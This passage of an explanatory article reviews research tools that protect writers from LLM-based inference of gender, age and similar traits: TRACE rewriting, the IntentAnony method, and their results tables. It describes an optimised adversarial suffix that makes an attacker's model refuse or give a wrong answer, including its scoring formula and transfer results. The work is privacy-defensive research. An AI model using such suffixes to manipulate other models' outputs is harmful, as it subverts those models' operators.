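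TRACE rewrites text to remove clues about the writer. A small Llama model first processes the text along with a question about the writer, and the system records which words receive the most attention, meaning those that most influence the model's next output. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o then takes the role of an attacker and generates a step-by-step explanation of how to infer the attribute. The system uses the words and the explanation to rewrite the passages that reveal the attribute, then repeats the process. For example, it might change "As his mother, I signed the form" to "I signed the form".

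RPS leaves the text alone and adds a suffix, a string of text chosen to make the attacker's model refuse. The software tries random changes to the suffix *s* and keeps those that raise the score

*J*(*s*) = log *P*(reply starts with "I") + β × log *P*(next word is "cannot" or "apologize", given "I"),

where β sets the weight of the second part. It first looks for a suffix that makes "I" the likely opening, then for one that also makes the refusal likely. The search can take up to 10,000 rounds and needs the model's word probabilities, so the researchers couldn't use it on GPT-4o or Gemini.

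The table shows how many attributes each model inferred correctly from the synthetic comments. GPT-4o did the rewriting. The earlier method, by Staab and colleagues, also uses an LLM to simulate an attacker.

| Attacker's model | Original text | Earlier rewriting method | TRACE | TRACE with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 53.7% | 23.1% | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 57.1% | 18.7% | 18.5% | 0% |
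| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 49.7% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 26.3% | 23.8% | – |

The earlier method already provided most of the protection against GPT-4o and Gemini. TRACE's advantage was larger on SynthPAI, where it cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.6% to 33.9%, while the earlier method cut it to 41.9%.

The near-zero figures overstate how well the suffix protects writers, because they count every refusal as a failed attack. An attacker who guesses at random whenever the model refuses would be right about 14% of the time on these comments. For gender, which has two options, these guesses would be right about half the time. TRACE alone had reduced Llama-2 13B's accuracy on gender from 79.3% to 52.8%, close to chance. It was less effective on age, where accuracy fell from 36.4% to 23.6%.

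Some models start to refuse and then answer anyway. For one of these, a small Qwen model, the researchers searched for a suffix that produces a wrong answer rather than a refusal, such as "male" for a woman. Combined with TRACE, the suffix reduced accuracy from 57.5% to 4.4%. However, the false label it gives the attacker could cause the writer other problems.

Suffixes worked on some models they weren't designed for. One suffix, optimised on three Llama models, reduced accuracy on two other Llama models to 6.9% and 0%. But those models are closely related, and an attacker who notices a strange string at the end of a post can delete it before running any model. The suffix is therefore useful mainly against bulk collection by people who don't check what they collect.

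Rewriting makes posts worse for readers. An LLM judge that assessed meaning, readability and invented content gave TRACE 86.7% with GPT-4o as the rewriter and 80.8% with GPT-3.5, compared with 88.3% and 91.7% for the earlier method. Posts with the suffix were about 98% similar in measured meaning to the originals, but that measure doesn't capture how odd the post looks to a human reader.

### Hiding only what the message doesn't need

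A parent who asks other parents for advice can't remove every sign of having a child. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes IntentAnony, a system that first identifies what the writer is trying to do, such as share information or express a feeling. For each attribute, it collects the cues that together support an inference and limits how much of that evidence may remain, on a five-step scale from minimal changes to complete removal. An LLM then rewrites the text within those limits. For example, a parenting forum post that says "my son starts school today" and describes the town could keep the mention of the son and lose a detail about the town.

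The researchers tested it on question-and-answer texts in the style of Reddit and on SynthPAI, using an LLM as the attacker. The table compares it with the same earlier method by Staab and colleagues. Utility combines meaning, readability, absence of invented content and similarity to the original wording.

| | Reddit-style: original | Earlier method | IntentAnony | SynthPAI: original | Earlier method | IntentAnony |
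|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 89.0% | 74.8% | 73.2% | 94.3% | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| Age | 50.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% | 38.7% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| Marital status | 75.7% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 83.3% | 42.6% | 48.9% |
| All eight attributes | 65.0% | 36.5% | 35.3% | 60.7% | 33.4% | 41.0% |
| Utility | 100% | 78.9% | 92.3% | 100% | 72.1% | 92.3% |

IntentAnony keeps the text much closer to the original, but the attacker still infers gender correctly about three times in four. If men and women are equally common, the attacker keeps around 60% of its original advantage over guessing, which would be right half the time. Some of this advantage remains because the system deliberately leaves in cues needed to convey the message.

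Whether IntentAnony is better depends on how much a writer cares about wording. The researchers' overall score matches the proportional fall in the attacker's accuracy minus the loss of utility, which gives privacy and utility equal weight. IntentAnony scores higher on both datasets. On SynthPAI, the earlier method reduces accuracy by 45% and loses 27.9 points of utility, while IntentAnony reduces it by 32% and loses 7.7 points. On these figures, the earlier method is better for a writer who gives utility less than about 0.6 times the weight of privacy, as someone hiding from a violent former partner probably would.

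Both systems need a capable LLM. If that model runs on a provider's server, the writer has to send the provider the text they want to protect. A language's grammar can also make rewriting harder. An Italian woman who wants to hide her gender can't write "Sono stanca" ("I'm tired", with a feminine ending) and has to find a phrase such as "Che stanchezza!" ("How tiring!").

A rewriting tool doesn't prohibit anyone from profiling the writer, so its protection lasts only until an attacker finds a model or a human reader who can still interpret the remaining cues. It also can't change copies of old posts that others have already collected, or what friends write in reply. When Khan and colleagues deleted the posts their system had relied on, it still inferred the attribute for nearly three users in four. Someone who starts rewriting after ten years on a forum would leave most of the evidence in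 place.
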